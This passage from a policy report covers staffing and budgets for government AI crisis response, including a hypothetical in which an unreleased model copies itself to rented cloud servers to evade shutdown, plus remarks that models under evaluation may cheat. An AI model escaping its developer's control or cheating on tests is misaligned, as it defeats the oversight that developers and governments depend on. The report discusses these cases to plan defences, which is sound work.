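The example also assumes that the extra staff produce nothing of value until they are needed. In practice, testers would find flaws and advise other agencies before then. If this work were worth half of what the extra staff cost, the net cost of employing them for 15 years without a need would fall from $870 million to $435 million.

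British electricity planners have much better data and still struggle with this. To calculate regret, they compare the cost to consumers of losing power with the cost of new capacity. The expert panel says officials set both figures more than ten years ago, and it wants the government to update them. The panel also says the grid operator would take some of the blame for a blackout but does not pay for excess capacity, though it found no evidence that the operator had substantially exploited this position. An agency asking for AI experts is in a similar position, so someone outside the agency should check its estimate of the loss from having too few.

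Another weakness is that futures left out of the table don't affect the result. Under the regret rule, even some of those included have no effect. In the example, deleting the year 6 row changes none of the maximums. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) showed that this is normal when costs are convex, meaning roughly that they rise ever more steeply on either side of the best choice. The result then depends almost entirely on two extreme scenarios.

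In 2015 the British grid operator analysed 19 scenarios for the winter of 2019–20 and recommended 47.8 gigawatts of capacity. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios alone determined that figure. A planner who avoids arguing about probabilities may end up arguing about which extremes to include, which is no easier.

Adding one more possible future can also change the staffing decision. Suppose the need appears in year 2 and the reserve is unavailable because its members' employers need them for the same emergency. The reserve's regret in that future is $912 million, slightly more than the largest regrets of the other two options, so the full team becomes the best choice under the regret rule. This future affects the choice equally whether its probability is 30 per cent or one in a million. Leaving out bad futures can also skew the result. The operator used fewer scenarios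 in its 2026 analysis than before, and added 0.4 gigawatts to the result for 2027–28 to keep supplies as secure as in earlier years. The panel supported the addition but called it ad hoc and asked for a more formal method.

Anderson and Zachary suggest a partial fix. Planners can state that an extreme future is less likely than the ordinary one it resembles, without giving a probability for either. The row in which the reserve never arrives would then count for less than the row in which it arrives on time.

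Regret also depends on which options are on the list, including options that nobody would choose. In the version where a year of gap costs $2 billion, the full team narrowly beats the reserve. Suppose a fourth option is added, which is to close even the small team, saving $26 million a year but leaving a gap of three years. Its maximum regret is more than $5.8 billion. But it would save $390 million over 15 quiet years, which raises the regret of every other option in that future by the same amount. The full team's maximum regret rises from $870 million to $1,260 million, while the reserve's stays at $912 million. The government would therefore switch from the full team to the reserve because of an option it would never choose.

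Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the cheapest in even one future, someone can make it win under the regret rule by adding a suitably designed alternative. They worry that firms could game public tenders this way. A department writing an options paper could skew the result in the same way, perhaps without noticing.

A defender of expected cost would say that these troubles come from refusing to use probabilities. Adding a bad option does not change the expected cost of the others, and an unlikely future gets little weight. Savage's 1954 theorem implies that any rule without probabilities will violate some condition that seems reasonable. Applied to pairs of options, the regret rule can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. A planner who refuses to state a probability still makes a choice that is sensible only if some futures are likelier than others, so it would be better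 to state the probability and let other people criticise it.

Supporters of the regret rule can reply that Savage's conditions are not the only reasonable ones. Anderson and Zachary cite work by the economist Jörg Stoye, who found a different set of eight conditions that lead to the regret rule. There is also the practical objection that telling officials to use probabilities does not help them hire a team when they cannot agree on what the probabilities are.

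The case for using expected cost is stronger, provided that planners use a range of probabilities and check whether the choice changes within it. The regret table is still useful because it shows officials the worst mistake they could make with each option. In the original example, both rules favour the reserve across a wide range of forecasts, but only if the reserve can start work within six months.

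## Listing the tasks government must be able to perform

A government needs to know what its staff will have to do before it can sensibly choose between a small team, a reserve and a full team. Defence and emergency planners often start from response tasks, such as ordering a cloud company to cut off a customer, rather than from the most likely crisis. They look for tasks that would help in many different crises. They call these tasks capabilities, and the method is known as capability-based planning.

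Suppose the most likely AI crisis has a 10 per cent chance of happening in the next few years, and six other, unrelated crises have a 5 per cent chance each (these figures are invented). The government then has a 10 per cent chance of needing to perform a task that helps only in the most likely crisis, and a 26 per cent chance of needing to perform one that helps in each of the other six, even though each of those six looks less worth preparing for.

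### Britain prepares for influenza

From 2008 to 2020 an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register, according to Mengesha and colleagues. But a coronavirus caused the pandemic that came, and the planners had not expected people without symptoms to spread it.

*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report, examined the UK's pandemic planning. In the 2017 risk register, officials had estimated that pandemic flu could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. They expected new infectious diseases, including coronaviruses, to cause symptoms in several thousand people and kill up to 100. By 18 November 2021, the UK had recorded 166,730 deaths from COVID-19. Officials had given pandemic flu and new infectious diseases the same likelihood score, four out of five, so their worst error was in the estimate of harm. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, told the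 committee that there had been "monomaniacal attention on pandemic flu".

Britain lacked the capacity to test large numbers of people for Covid-19, and it stopped community testing in March 2020. Mass testing would help against almost any new infection. A planner who had started by listing the tasks government must be able to perform would probably have included it without having to guess which virus was coming.

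But British officials already had much of the right list. In a 2016 exercise on MERS, a coronavirus, they found that they needed clearer rules on quarantine and protective equipment, and a plan for community testing. Another exercise that year, Cygnus, showed that the country was not ready even for a severe flu pandemic. The committee found that the government had not put the main lessons of Cygnus into practice before COVID-19 arrived. A better list would have made little difference without funding for the tasks on it.

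### What the British assessments cover

The National Security Risk Assessment is the classified version of the register. For each risk, a lead department describes a reasonable worst case and scores its likelihood and impact. Mengesha and colleagues say the assessment applies the two-year limit mentioned earlier and also excludes risks that officials expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years.

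According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials now assess non-malicious risks over five years, but still assess malicious risks over two because these change quickly. A deliberate AI-assisted attack would therefore be assessed over two years. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that "if you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

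If experts are even roughly right, the likelihood limit should exclude little. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri and colleagues consulted 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion) within five years on present trends. That is about 2 per cent a year, or 2,000 times the limit. These estimates may well be too high. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe by 2031 would be at least 85 per cent, so either the categories overlap heavily or the experts were too pessimistic. But even if the experts overestimated the risks by a factor of 100, the risks would still be well above the limit.

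A bigger obstacle is that the government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. Officials assess such risks separately, and the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them. Departments must explain how chronic risks could worsen sudden emergencies, so the main assessment does include AI, as something that makes cyberattacks faster and easier. This approach suits job losses or growing dependence on AI, but an AI system that escaped its developer's control would be an emergency in its own right.

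The National Capabilities Assessment checks whether the government could cope with the worst cases. The UK Government (2025) justified such checks in its *Resilience Action Plan* by arguing that nobody can predict exactly how a risk will unfold, so some tools have to work for all risks. In 2026 officials examined 23 response capabilities, and a separate team challenged their conclusions for the first time, according to the Cabinet Office's progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

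This assessment may have some of the same gaps as the risk assessment. Officials test the 23 capabilities against planning assumptions, which the Lords committee says they draw from the risks already in the National Security Risk Assessment. The tests would still cover many consequences of an AI crisis, since a hospital without power needs a generator whatever caused the power cut. Tasks that act on the AI system itself are easier to miss, because no flood or heatwave requires them. The government is reviewing how it assesses risks and may consider several scenarios for each risk from 2027.

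### From scenarios to a ranked list

Mengesha and colleagues designed their method to add the missing AI scenarios. They chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattacks.

Planners who collect scenarios without a system tend to choose whatever worries people at the time. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used in the 2000s concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of tasks. To make their own choices visible, Mengesha and colleagues first chose three questions for each class, with two possible answers per question, and then looked for a scenario to fit every combination.

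| Class of threat | Questions that define the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated or widespread? Is the harm tangible? Has AI been improving itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is the user authorised to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is the user authorised? Is access concentrated or widespread? |
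| AI and cyberattacks | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is access concentrated or widespread? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three questions with two possible answers each give eight combinations, so four classes should produce 32 scenarios. The paper mentions 28 in one place and 29 in another without explaining the difference. Where several scenarios fitted one combination, the team usually kept the most severe one.

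They then wrote each response task as an action applied to a target. For example, "contain" applied to "deployment" means cutting off an AI system that people are already using, and applied to "compute" it means cutting off the computers the system runs on. This format is useful for staffing because it is easier to identify who would switch off a particular set of computers than who would "improve AI readiness".

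For each task in each scenario, the raters answer three yes-or-no questions:

- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for the task?
- *Deployable*: could a competent government do it in time without specific preparation?
- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it because nothing could realistically replace it?

Raters also score effectiveness and side effects, which the paper calls externalities, from 1 to 3. Effectiveness ranges from making no difference to changing the course of the crisis. Side effects range from nothing beyond the money and effort spent to severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were never in much danger. Raters write down their reasons before scoring.

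A task that gets a "no" to the deployable question stays on the list, and the government has to prepare it in advance. For a staffing plan, "no" may therefore be the most useful answer.

The last step is to apply a decision rule. Mengesha and colleagues set conditions that a task must meet and calculate the share of scenarios in which it meets them. They don't average the ratings, because high effectiveness could then hide severe side effects.

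| Rule | A task counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No regret | is applicable, helps at least partly and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive only | changes the course of the crisis without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | is necessary and helps at least partly |
| Worst case | meets the load-bearing conditions in a scenario that threatens humanity's existence |

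### An example: a model on rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues mention a crisis in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers that agency would need, but they publish no ratings for the crisis. The details and ratings here are invented to show how the method works.

On day 0 the model copies itself out of its developer's systems and rents computers through a front company. On day 3 the cloud company reports a suspicious customer to the government, but refuses to cut off the paying account without a legal order. On day 5 the model copies itself to a second cloud company, this time abroad.

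Raters judge each task at the earliest moment when it is needed, a well-meaning government would know this and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. They therefore rate the order to shut down the computers as of day 3, because before then the government doesn't know where the model is. Raters also assume that no earlier step that would have made the task easier was taken, so they rate joint action with the second country as if the shutdown order never came.

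| Task | Rated on | Necessary? | Possible without preparation? | Effectiveness | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for unauthorised copies of the model | Day 0 | No | No | 3 | 2 |
| Order the cloud company to shut the computers down | Day 3 | Yes | No | 3 | 2 |
| Put one agency in charge | Day 3 | Yes | No | 2 | 1 |
| Warn other cloud companies | Day 3 | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Act jointly with the second country | Day 5 | Yes | No | 3 | 2 |

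The search is rated "no" for necessary only because the cloud company happened to notice its strange customer. If it hadn't, the search would have been the government's only way to find the model, and the rating would be "yes". Small details of a scenario can change a rating, which is one reason to use many scenarios.

The shutdown order has to arrive before day 5, when it becomes much less effective. Two days may be enough for a lawyer who has a draft order ready and knows which law to use, but probably not for a government that first has to find out whether such a law exists. Officials would also need the power to see the cloud company's customer records, or they might shut down the wrong computers.

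Deciding who is in charge could take just as long. In the United States, CAISI and CISA could each reasonably expect the other to lead. Britain gives every listed risk a lead department, but Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out AI response tasks across departments.

All five tasks count under the no-regret rule. The decisive-only rule excludes two of them, putting an agency in charge and warning other companies, because neither would stop the model. Those two are the only tasks that count under the do-no-harm rule.

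### What the pilot found

The pilot's results show the same pattern. Mobilising institutions is necessary in nearly every crisis but seldom ends one, so under the decisive-only rule it fell from near the top to 4 per cent of scenarios. Containing a system already in use rose to 32 per cent, the highest of any task.

Mengesha and colleagues conclude that governments should improve coordination first, partly because it costs little. They suggest naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking what contacts governments already have with AI developers, vendors and allied regulators. They cite research by the British think tank Chatham House, which found that officials built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, although they could have built them beforehand.

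The pilot also compared what each class of crisis would require with what a government could improvise. The gap was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, compared with 38 per cent for biology and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. This is plausible, since governments already have public health agencies and cyber defenders but have never had to recapture an AI system.

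In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 tasks that the team rated were all necessary at once. If that is right, a government that can perform only 11 of those 12 might be little better off than one that can perform none. For example, the ability to find an escaped model and the ability to shut it down are each useless without the other.

Even a government that can perform all 12 tasks could easily fail. If each task had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, a response that needed all 12 would work only 28 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per task, it would work 54 per cent of the time. For a planner with a fixed budget, this means spending on the weakest task before adding a second expert to a strong one.

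The pilot is too limited to show that being able to perform only some of the tasks is worthless. Twelve was the highest number of tasks rated necessary in any scenario, not the average. The research team built the scenarios, favouring severe ones, and then rated which tasks would be necessary in a kind of crisis that no government has faced. It also counted a task as necessary if other necessary measures depend on it, so one long chain of steps could account for much of the total. The team calls its counts lower bounds because it had not rated the other 52 tasks. Some of those might also be necessary, but examining them closely might reveal substitutes that the raters had not thought of.

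Real responses can also succeed in part. An order that reaches three out of four cloud companies might slow an escaped model enough for someone to find the remaining copies. But a model that can copy itself needs only one surviving copy, so partial success helps less than it does in a power cut, where the benefit is proportional to the supply restored. The all-or-nothing argument is therefore strongest for a model that can copy itself freely and weaker for most other crises. In the biology scenarios, few tasks were indispensable, so a government could improve its response one task at a time.

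The raters also assumed a competent government with ordinary capacity. An agency that has lost a third of its staff, as CISA did, may be unable to improvise things they thought any government could do.

Most of these weaknesses could be reduced with a modest amount of work. Rating 65 tasks against 28 scenarios means 1,820 combinations. If five experts each spent 15 minutes (a guess) rating every combination, the job would take 2,275 hours in total, a little more than one person's working year. Mengesha and colleagues also tried using language models as raters, but say the models' ratings must first be checked against those of experts.

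### Checking the list against other futures

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures, built from six uncertainties: AI capability, access to AI, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. AI progress slows in two of the futures, continues in two and accelerates sharply in one. The Office deliberately gives no probabilities. The OECD's scenarios, mentioned earlier, cover a similar range.

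The British officials chose their scenarios differently from Mengesha and colleagues. For the first set, in 2023, they started with 32 combinations, removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, and had experts vote on the remaining 13. This gives policymakers a manageable number of coherent scenarios, but it also reintroduces judgements about likelihood, so the combination that actually happens might be one they removed as implausible.

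A planner can use the five futures to check a list of tasks, although they don't specify what a government would have to do in each. Mengesha and colleagues found that every crisis in their library could happen in at least two of the five. Only about 14 per cent fitted "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and security measures contain most of the harm. The need for many of their tasks therefore depends on AI continuing to improve, so a planner who expects a plateau could reasonably choose a shorter list.

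Cyber tasks would stay on even the shorter list, since AI-enabled attacks are common in Slow Burn too. Slow Burn may also underestimate AI progress. It assumes that in 2030 AI still won't be able to produce scientific breakthroughs on its own, which is harder to believe after this autumn's results in mathematics.

The futures also affect which tasks are useful. In "Open Frontier", freely available models are nearly as good as the best private ones. Ordering one developer to withdraw a dangerous model would achieve little, because people could run a similar one on their own computers. A government would get more from staff who find and repair the flaws that such models exploit. In "Take-Off", where the United States controls access to the leading systems, Britain would depend much more on officials who can obtain American cooperation.

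A 2024 study by Akash Wasil and colleagues examined how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats to national security. Mengesha and colleagues group it with other work that starts from a single threat or a few hand-picked scenarios. It remains useful as an early attempt to find gaps in the government's response, but it predates the staff cuts of 2025, so it can't show what US agencies can do now.

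### From tasks to skills

A list of tasks still doesn't tell a personnel office whom to hire. The eight kinds of technical expert mentioned earlier can help with that. They come from *Building AI Surge Capacity*, which LawAI, a legal research organisation, also publishes:

- foundational research and safety engineering
- model evaluation and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses
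- interactions between several AI agents
- engineering and hardware
- defence against deliberate attacks on AI systems
- security of the applications built on AI
- data integrity and forensics
- systems safety and risk governance

The next table matches them to the tasks in the example. The matches are inferences, and the last column lists people the typology leaves out.

| Task | Technical skills | Other staff |
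|---|---|---|
| Search for unauthorised copies | Forensics, hardware, model evaluation | Intelligence analysts |
| Order a shutdown | Hardware, systems safety | Lawyers, an official with authority to sign |
| Put one agency in charge | Risk governance | Emergency planners, senior officials |
| Warn other cloud companies | Defence against attacks, application security | Staff with contacts at the companies |
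| Act jointly with another country | Forensics, to supply convincing evidence | Diplomats, lawyers |

The shutdown order depends most on lawyers and on officials with the authority to issue it. The eight categories include neither, so an agency that hired only from those categories could find the escaped model but be unable to stop it.

Several tasks also need the same skills. A forensics specialist could help with the search and later prepare evidence for another government, so counting specialists separately for each task would produce too many posts. Sharing specialists works less well when several tasks have to happen at once, as they might in a loss-of-control crisis. One specialist can't search for new copies while briefing foreign officials, or do either for 24 hours a day.

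LawAI's study recommends that agencies begin with an inventory of their current experts, including their skills and security clearances. An agency can then compare the inventory with the skills its tasks require. This would have helped the IRS before it lost its AI staff. The inventory should also record who has done the work before. An employee who has obtained an emergency order from a court may be more useful on day 3 than several who have only read about doing so.

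Mengesha and colleagues identify what a government should be able to do, but deliberately leave out what should trigger investment in tasks that may never be needed, which they call "a real limit". Their method also produces a ranking without a budget, so it can't determine how much to spend on one class of crisis at the expense of another.

A planner can fill part of the gap by applying the lead-time rule to each task, though the resulting order may differ from the ranking. Putting one agency in charge ranks high but could take only a few weeks, while the power to shut down rented computers might require a new law, followed by months of hiring and training. If so, work on the law should start first, even if the government expects to need the lead agency more often.

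## Turning tasks into posts and a budget

Once a planner has a list of tasks, the next step is to estimate how many posts each one needs and what it will cost. IFP did this for CAISI in spring 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos. It estimated how many people CAISI would need for each duty assigned by the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary, then compared the results with staffing at similar bodies such as UK AISI.

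IFP costed two versions of the centre. The limited version, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, write baseline standards and send a small team to international standards bodies. The equipped version, at $84 million, would carry out every duty on the list. It would test more thoroughly and more often, help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI projects, and write responses to AI incidents into industry standards.

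### From salaries to $84 million

IFP divides the work into four streams. The costs in this table are IFP's figures for the equipped version, and the post counts are a reconstruction.

| Work stream | Cost per year | Technical posts at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5m | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6m | 70 |
| Monitor AI and run evaluations | $13.7m | 39 |
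| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2m | 29 |
| **Total** | **$52.0m** | **about 149** |

The post counts assume that the four sums consist entirely of staff costs. That seems likely, because IFP adds support staff, contracts and computing afterwards. (The four counts add up to 148 because of rounding.)

IFP budgets about $350,000 per post. It starts from a salary of $195,200, the 2025 maximum in Washington for GS-15, the highest grade on the main federal pay scale. It then multiplies the salary by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone. The multiplier comes from NIST's 2025 budget, in which internal running costs were 1.78 times salaries.

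IFP then allows one support post for every six to ten technical posts and adds 10 per cent for other overheads. On top of that it adds 10 per cent for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. With one support post for every eight technical ones, the sum goes like this:

| Step | Running total |
|---|---|
| Four work streams | $52.0m |
| Add support staff | $58.5m |
| Add 10 per cent for overheads | $64.4m |
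| Add contracts ($6.4m) and computing ($5.1m) | $75.9m |

A ratio of 10:1 gives $74 million and 6:1 gives $79 million, so the reconstruction falls $5 million to $10 million short of IFP's total. Larger leadership and operations teams might explain the difference. IFP has published its whole calculation as a spreadsheet, which is a better starting point than this reconstruction for anyone adapting the estimate.

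Dividing $84 million by 149 gives about $565,000 per technical post with everything included. An agency that budgets only for the salary would cover about a third of that. At the same rate, the limited version's $26 million would pay for about 46 technical posts.

IFP acknowledges that its single pay rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. These errors partly cancel out. For example, the total stays the same if 20 administrators cost 50 per cent less than the standard rate and 20 senior researchers cost 50 per cent more. The extra 10 per cent for overheads is more doubtful, because the 1.8 multiplier already covers NIST's internal running costs and some of them may be counted twice. Removing the extra 10 per cent would cut the total by about $7.6 million a year.

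### Work outside the estimate

IFP based its estimate on CAISI's official duties rather than on a set of crises, so it omits some response tasks. In the earlier example of a model that copies itself to rented computers, CAISI could, if equipped, help search for the copies and warn other companies, but none of the four streams is meant to pay for the lawyers and diplomats the response would also need.

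The $84 million is also not the full cost of government testing, because IFP expects the energy and homeland security departments to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and those departments would pay their own experts. IFP gives few posts to tests of general ability, since companies already do these well. It calls its figures conservative for work on hidden backdoors and resistance to attack, where good tests are still an unsolved research problem and many more people could be useful. IFP has a reason to say this because it wants a bigger CAISI, but its point about unsolved research is fair.

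A planner can check a headcount by estimating the workload. Suppose 60 models a year need testing and each takes four evaluators three weeks (these figures are invented). That is 720 person-weeks, or about 16 people working 44 weeks a year. Testing would then fill about 16 of IFP's 39 posts for monitoring and running evaluations, leaving 23 for studying foreign AI and working with intelligence agencies. If each test took six weeks, only about six posts would be left for that other work.

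Keeping one forensics specialist on duty at all times for emergencies takes five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works about 34 of them after leave. At IFP's rate, those five people would cost $1.75 million a year.

The estimate also contains no date for AGI or for any other AI capability. It gives the yearly cost of a team of a given size, so a planner who expects AGI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2060 could both use it. They would disagree about when to move from the $26 million team to the $84 million one.

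IFP argues that $84 million is good value because it is about the price of one F-35A fighter, but the government buys a fighter once and would pay for the team every year. The comparison shows that the United States can afford the team, which few people would dispute. To show that the team is worth having, IFP would need an estimate of the harm the team would prevent.

### How long a test stays useful

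IFP expects CAISI to need most of its engineers at the start because it assumes finished tests will last for many years. Once the tests are built, the engineers could move to other work, such as running them. However, Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score too highly for the test to distinguish them. Test questions also leak into training data, and developers tune their models to do well on popular tests.

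If the 70 people in IFP's second stream spent two years building a first set of tests, that would be 140 person-years of work. (IFP doesn't say how long building would take, and some of the 70 would write standards instead.) Dividing 140 by the number of years the tests last gives the number of builders CAISI would need permanently.

| Tests last | Builders needed if a replacement takes as much work as the original | Builders needed if it takes half as much |
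|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 18 | 9 |
| 4 years | 35 | 18 |
| 2 years | 70 | 35 |
| 1 year | 140 | 70 |

If the tests last eight years, 52 engineers can move to other work after the first two years. If the tests last two years and replacing them is as hard as building them was, none of the engineers can move, and CAISI would need 52 extra posts for the work that IFP expects them to take on. The extra posts would cost about $18 million a year, before support and computing.

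Replacement tests will probably cost less than the originals, because engineers can reuse software, secure computers and contacts with weapons scientists. A government can also keep its tests secret to slow leaks, though models would still become too capable for the tests. A saturated test may already have served its purpose. If a model gets a perfect score on a test of whether it can help an amateur make a pathogen, the government has its answer and can turn to testing the model's safeguards.

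Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that create new questions each time they run or receive new ones every month. These tests would probably take longer to build but less work to replace. A planner with no better information could assume that a test lasts two years and takes half as much work to replace as to build, and so keep 35 of the 70 builders permanently.

### What Congress has provided

CAISI has received far less than even the limited version would cost. Congress gave it $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for computing projects at federal agencies, also lent it $10 million spread over 2025 and 2026, bringing the total to about $15 million a year.

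The loan is a poor basis for permanent posts. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that in February 2024 the fund began requiring agencies to repay at least half of new investments, and that in May 2025 it moved towards full repayment. If the earlier rule applies to CAISI, it owes at least $5 million, or half a year's appropriation.

This table shows roughly how many technical posts each sum would cover at $565,000 each.

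| Sum per year | Where it comes from | Technical posts |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 18 |
| $15m | The same, with the loan | 27 |
| $20m | H.R. 9363, a House bill | 35 |
| $27m | The President's request for fiscal 2027 | 48 |
| $84m | IFP's equipped version | 149 |
| $100m | Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate | 177 |

The President's request is close to IFP's limited version. It includes $16 million for expansion, partly to test new models quickly and to evaluate Chinese ones. Officials prepared it before Anthropic released Mythos, so they might ask for more now.

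H.R. 9363 would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate. The House science committee approved the bill in June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. Its sponsor, the California Republican Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

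Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a different explanation. A House rule stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, and the ceiling for CAISI was $20 million. If so, the $20 million figure reflects a procedural limit and is little guide to how many people CAISI needs. In July Obernolte said the amount needed would be "closer to $100 million a year". FedScoop reports no count of posts behind the $100 million figure, so that figure is weak support for IFP's estimate.

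By early December 2026, Congress had not settled CAISI's budget for fiscal 2027. It had passed none of the year's regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, and a stopgap law is keeping military construction largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). CAISI appears to be in the same position, since Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still put its funding at $10 million a year in November. The summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $1.1 billion for NIST but does not list CAISI separately.

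The larger sum could return through the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million for CAISI. Obernolte and his Democratic colleague Lori Trahan published a draft in June, then split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that House Republicans want to pass the legislation, with $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, before the new Congress meets on 3 January. Even if it passes, the legislation would only authorise that money. The partnership behind the draft is also under strain. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Trahan is rewriting a related AI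 safety bill and may proceed without Obernolte.

The Commerce Department could move some money itself. IFP points to NIST's main research account of about $1.1 billion, of which roughly 70 per cent is flexible. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million this way would take nearly a tenth of the flexible money, and NIST's other laboratories would lose it. NIST's AI funding alone could not cover the increase. A letter to House appropriators from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including IFP, puts that funding at $55 million for fiscal 2026, which includes CAISI's $10 million.

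Because CAISI's funding is so uncertain, its managers would benefit from ranking posts by priority. They could fill the first 18 with the money they have, and would know which 17 to add if $20 million arrived. A plan written only for $84 million would not help them decide how to spend $20 million.

### Comparison with Britain

Britain already spends about what IFP proposes. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, reports more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. In October the government announced a further £120 million for it in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement doesn't give the number of years, but spread over three, the money would raise the institute's yearly budget by about 60 per cent.

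Transformer calculates that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, which implies a UK AISI budget of nearly $90 million. The Associated Press puts the funding ratio at about eight, mainly because it leaves out CAISI's loan.

IFP expects to employ about 149 technical people for slightly less than that. UK AISI spends up to $900,000 per technical employee, compared with $565,000 in IFP's estimate. Grants to outside researchers probably explain part of the difference, and UK AISI's "more than 100" technical employees could mean well over 100. But UK AISI also gets computing through a separate programme, so IFP's total may be too low for the number of people it wants.

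Money doesn't explain all of the difference in results between UK AISI and CAISI. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, though CAISI may have found some that nobody published. CAISI was only marginally involved in the government's decisions about Mythos and Fable, even though it seems to have tested one of the models days before that model went offline. UK AISI's chief technology officer advises the Prime Minister on AI, and hiring a hundred more evaluators would not give CAISI that kind of influence.

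IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on AI evaluation as a share of the government budget. That is nearly ten times what Britain spends, but US federal spending is only about four times British public spending, at roughly $7 trillion a year against $1.7 trillion. At that ratio, the United States would match Britain's share by spending around $350 million a year. IFP may have counted only part of British public spending.

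Even the lower figure would be a poor target, because testing a model costs about the same in Washington as in London. A larger government has more agencies to advise and more systems to protect, so its costs should rise somewhat with its size. But building and running tests makes up most of IFP's staff costs, and the number of new models is the same for both countries.

The EU AI Office is harder to use as a benchmark because its headcount includes staff who enforce the AI Act, a duty that neither CAISI nor UK AISI has. A planner should compare only the staff who test models, or add enforcement staff to the American and British plans.

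### Replacing evaluators with AI

AI agents can already do much of the work in IFP's two largest streams. Building tests is mostly programming, which agents are very good at. Running the tests involves trying many software set-ups to find the one in which a model performs best, and an agent can do this overnight. Evaluators also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. An agent can read those pages in minutes.

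People would still have to check the agents' work, as they did when language models drafted most of the RAND review. Checking matters even more in evaluation, because the model under test may cheat. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an AI agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way, which only a record of every step will reveal. A second AI model could review that record, but someone has to establish that it catches what a good evaluator would catch. If the same developer made both models, they may have the same blind spots, and the developer has an interest in the result. An agency that has already lost its checkers may decide to do without them, as an Agriculture Department official proposed in October.

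If AI doubled each expert's output, the effect on IFP's equipped version would depend on which work sped up. Doubling is a fairly cautious assumption for technical work, given how much METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

| Assumption | Technical posts | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change in output | 149 | $84m |
| Output doubles in all four streams | 74 | $42m |
| Output doubles only in building and running tests | 94 | $53m |
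| The same, but 30 per cent of that work is checking, which people do at the old speed | 110 | $62m |

The last row is probably the most realistic, though the 30 per cent is a guess. The costs assume that computing shrinks with the staff, but running agents would increase it. Doubling IFP's original computing allowance would add about $6 million.

The workload may grow as well. If faster AI progress cuts the useful life of a test from two years to one, CAISI has to build twice as many tests a year, and it would still need 70 builders even if each engineer's output doubled. Developers using AI may also release models more often.

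CAISI could measure how far to trust agents before it gives up any posts. It could give them old evaluations in which people found cheating or faulty questions, and count how many of those problems the agents miss. If they miss very few, CAISI can leave the next vacancies unfilled, which is easier to reverse than dismissing staff. Any such savings apply to a team of 149, but CAISI's current appropriation pays for about 18 technical posts, and halving those would leave nine people to cover hacking, biology, chemistry, foreign models and everything else.

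## Recruiting, keeping and calling up experts

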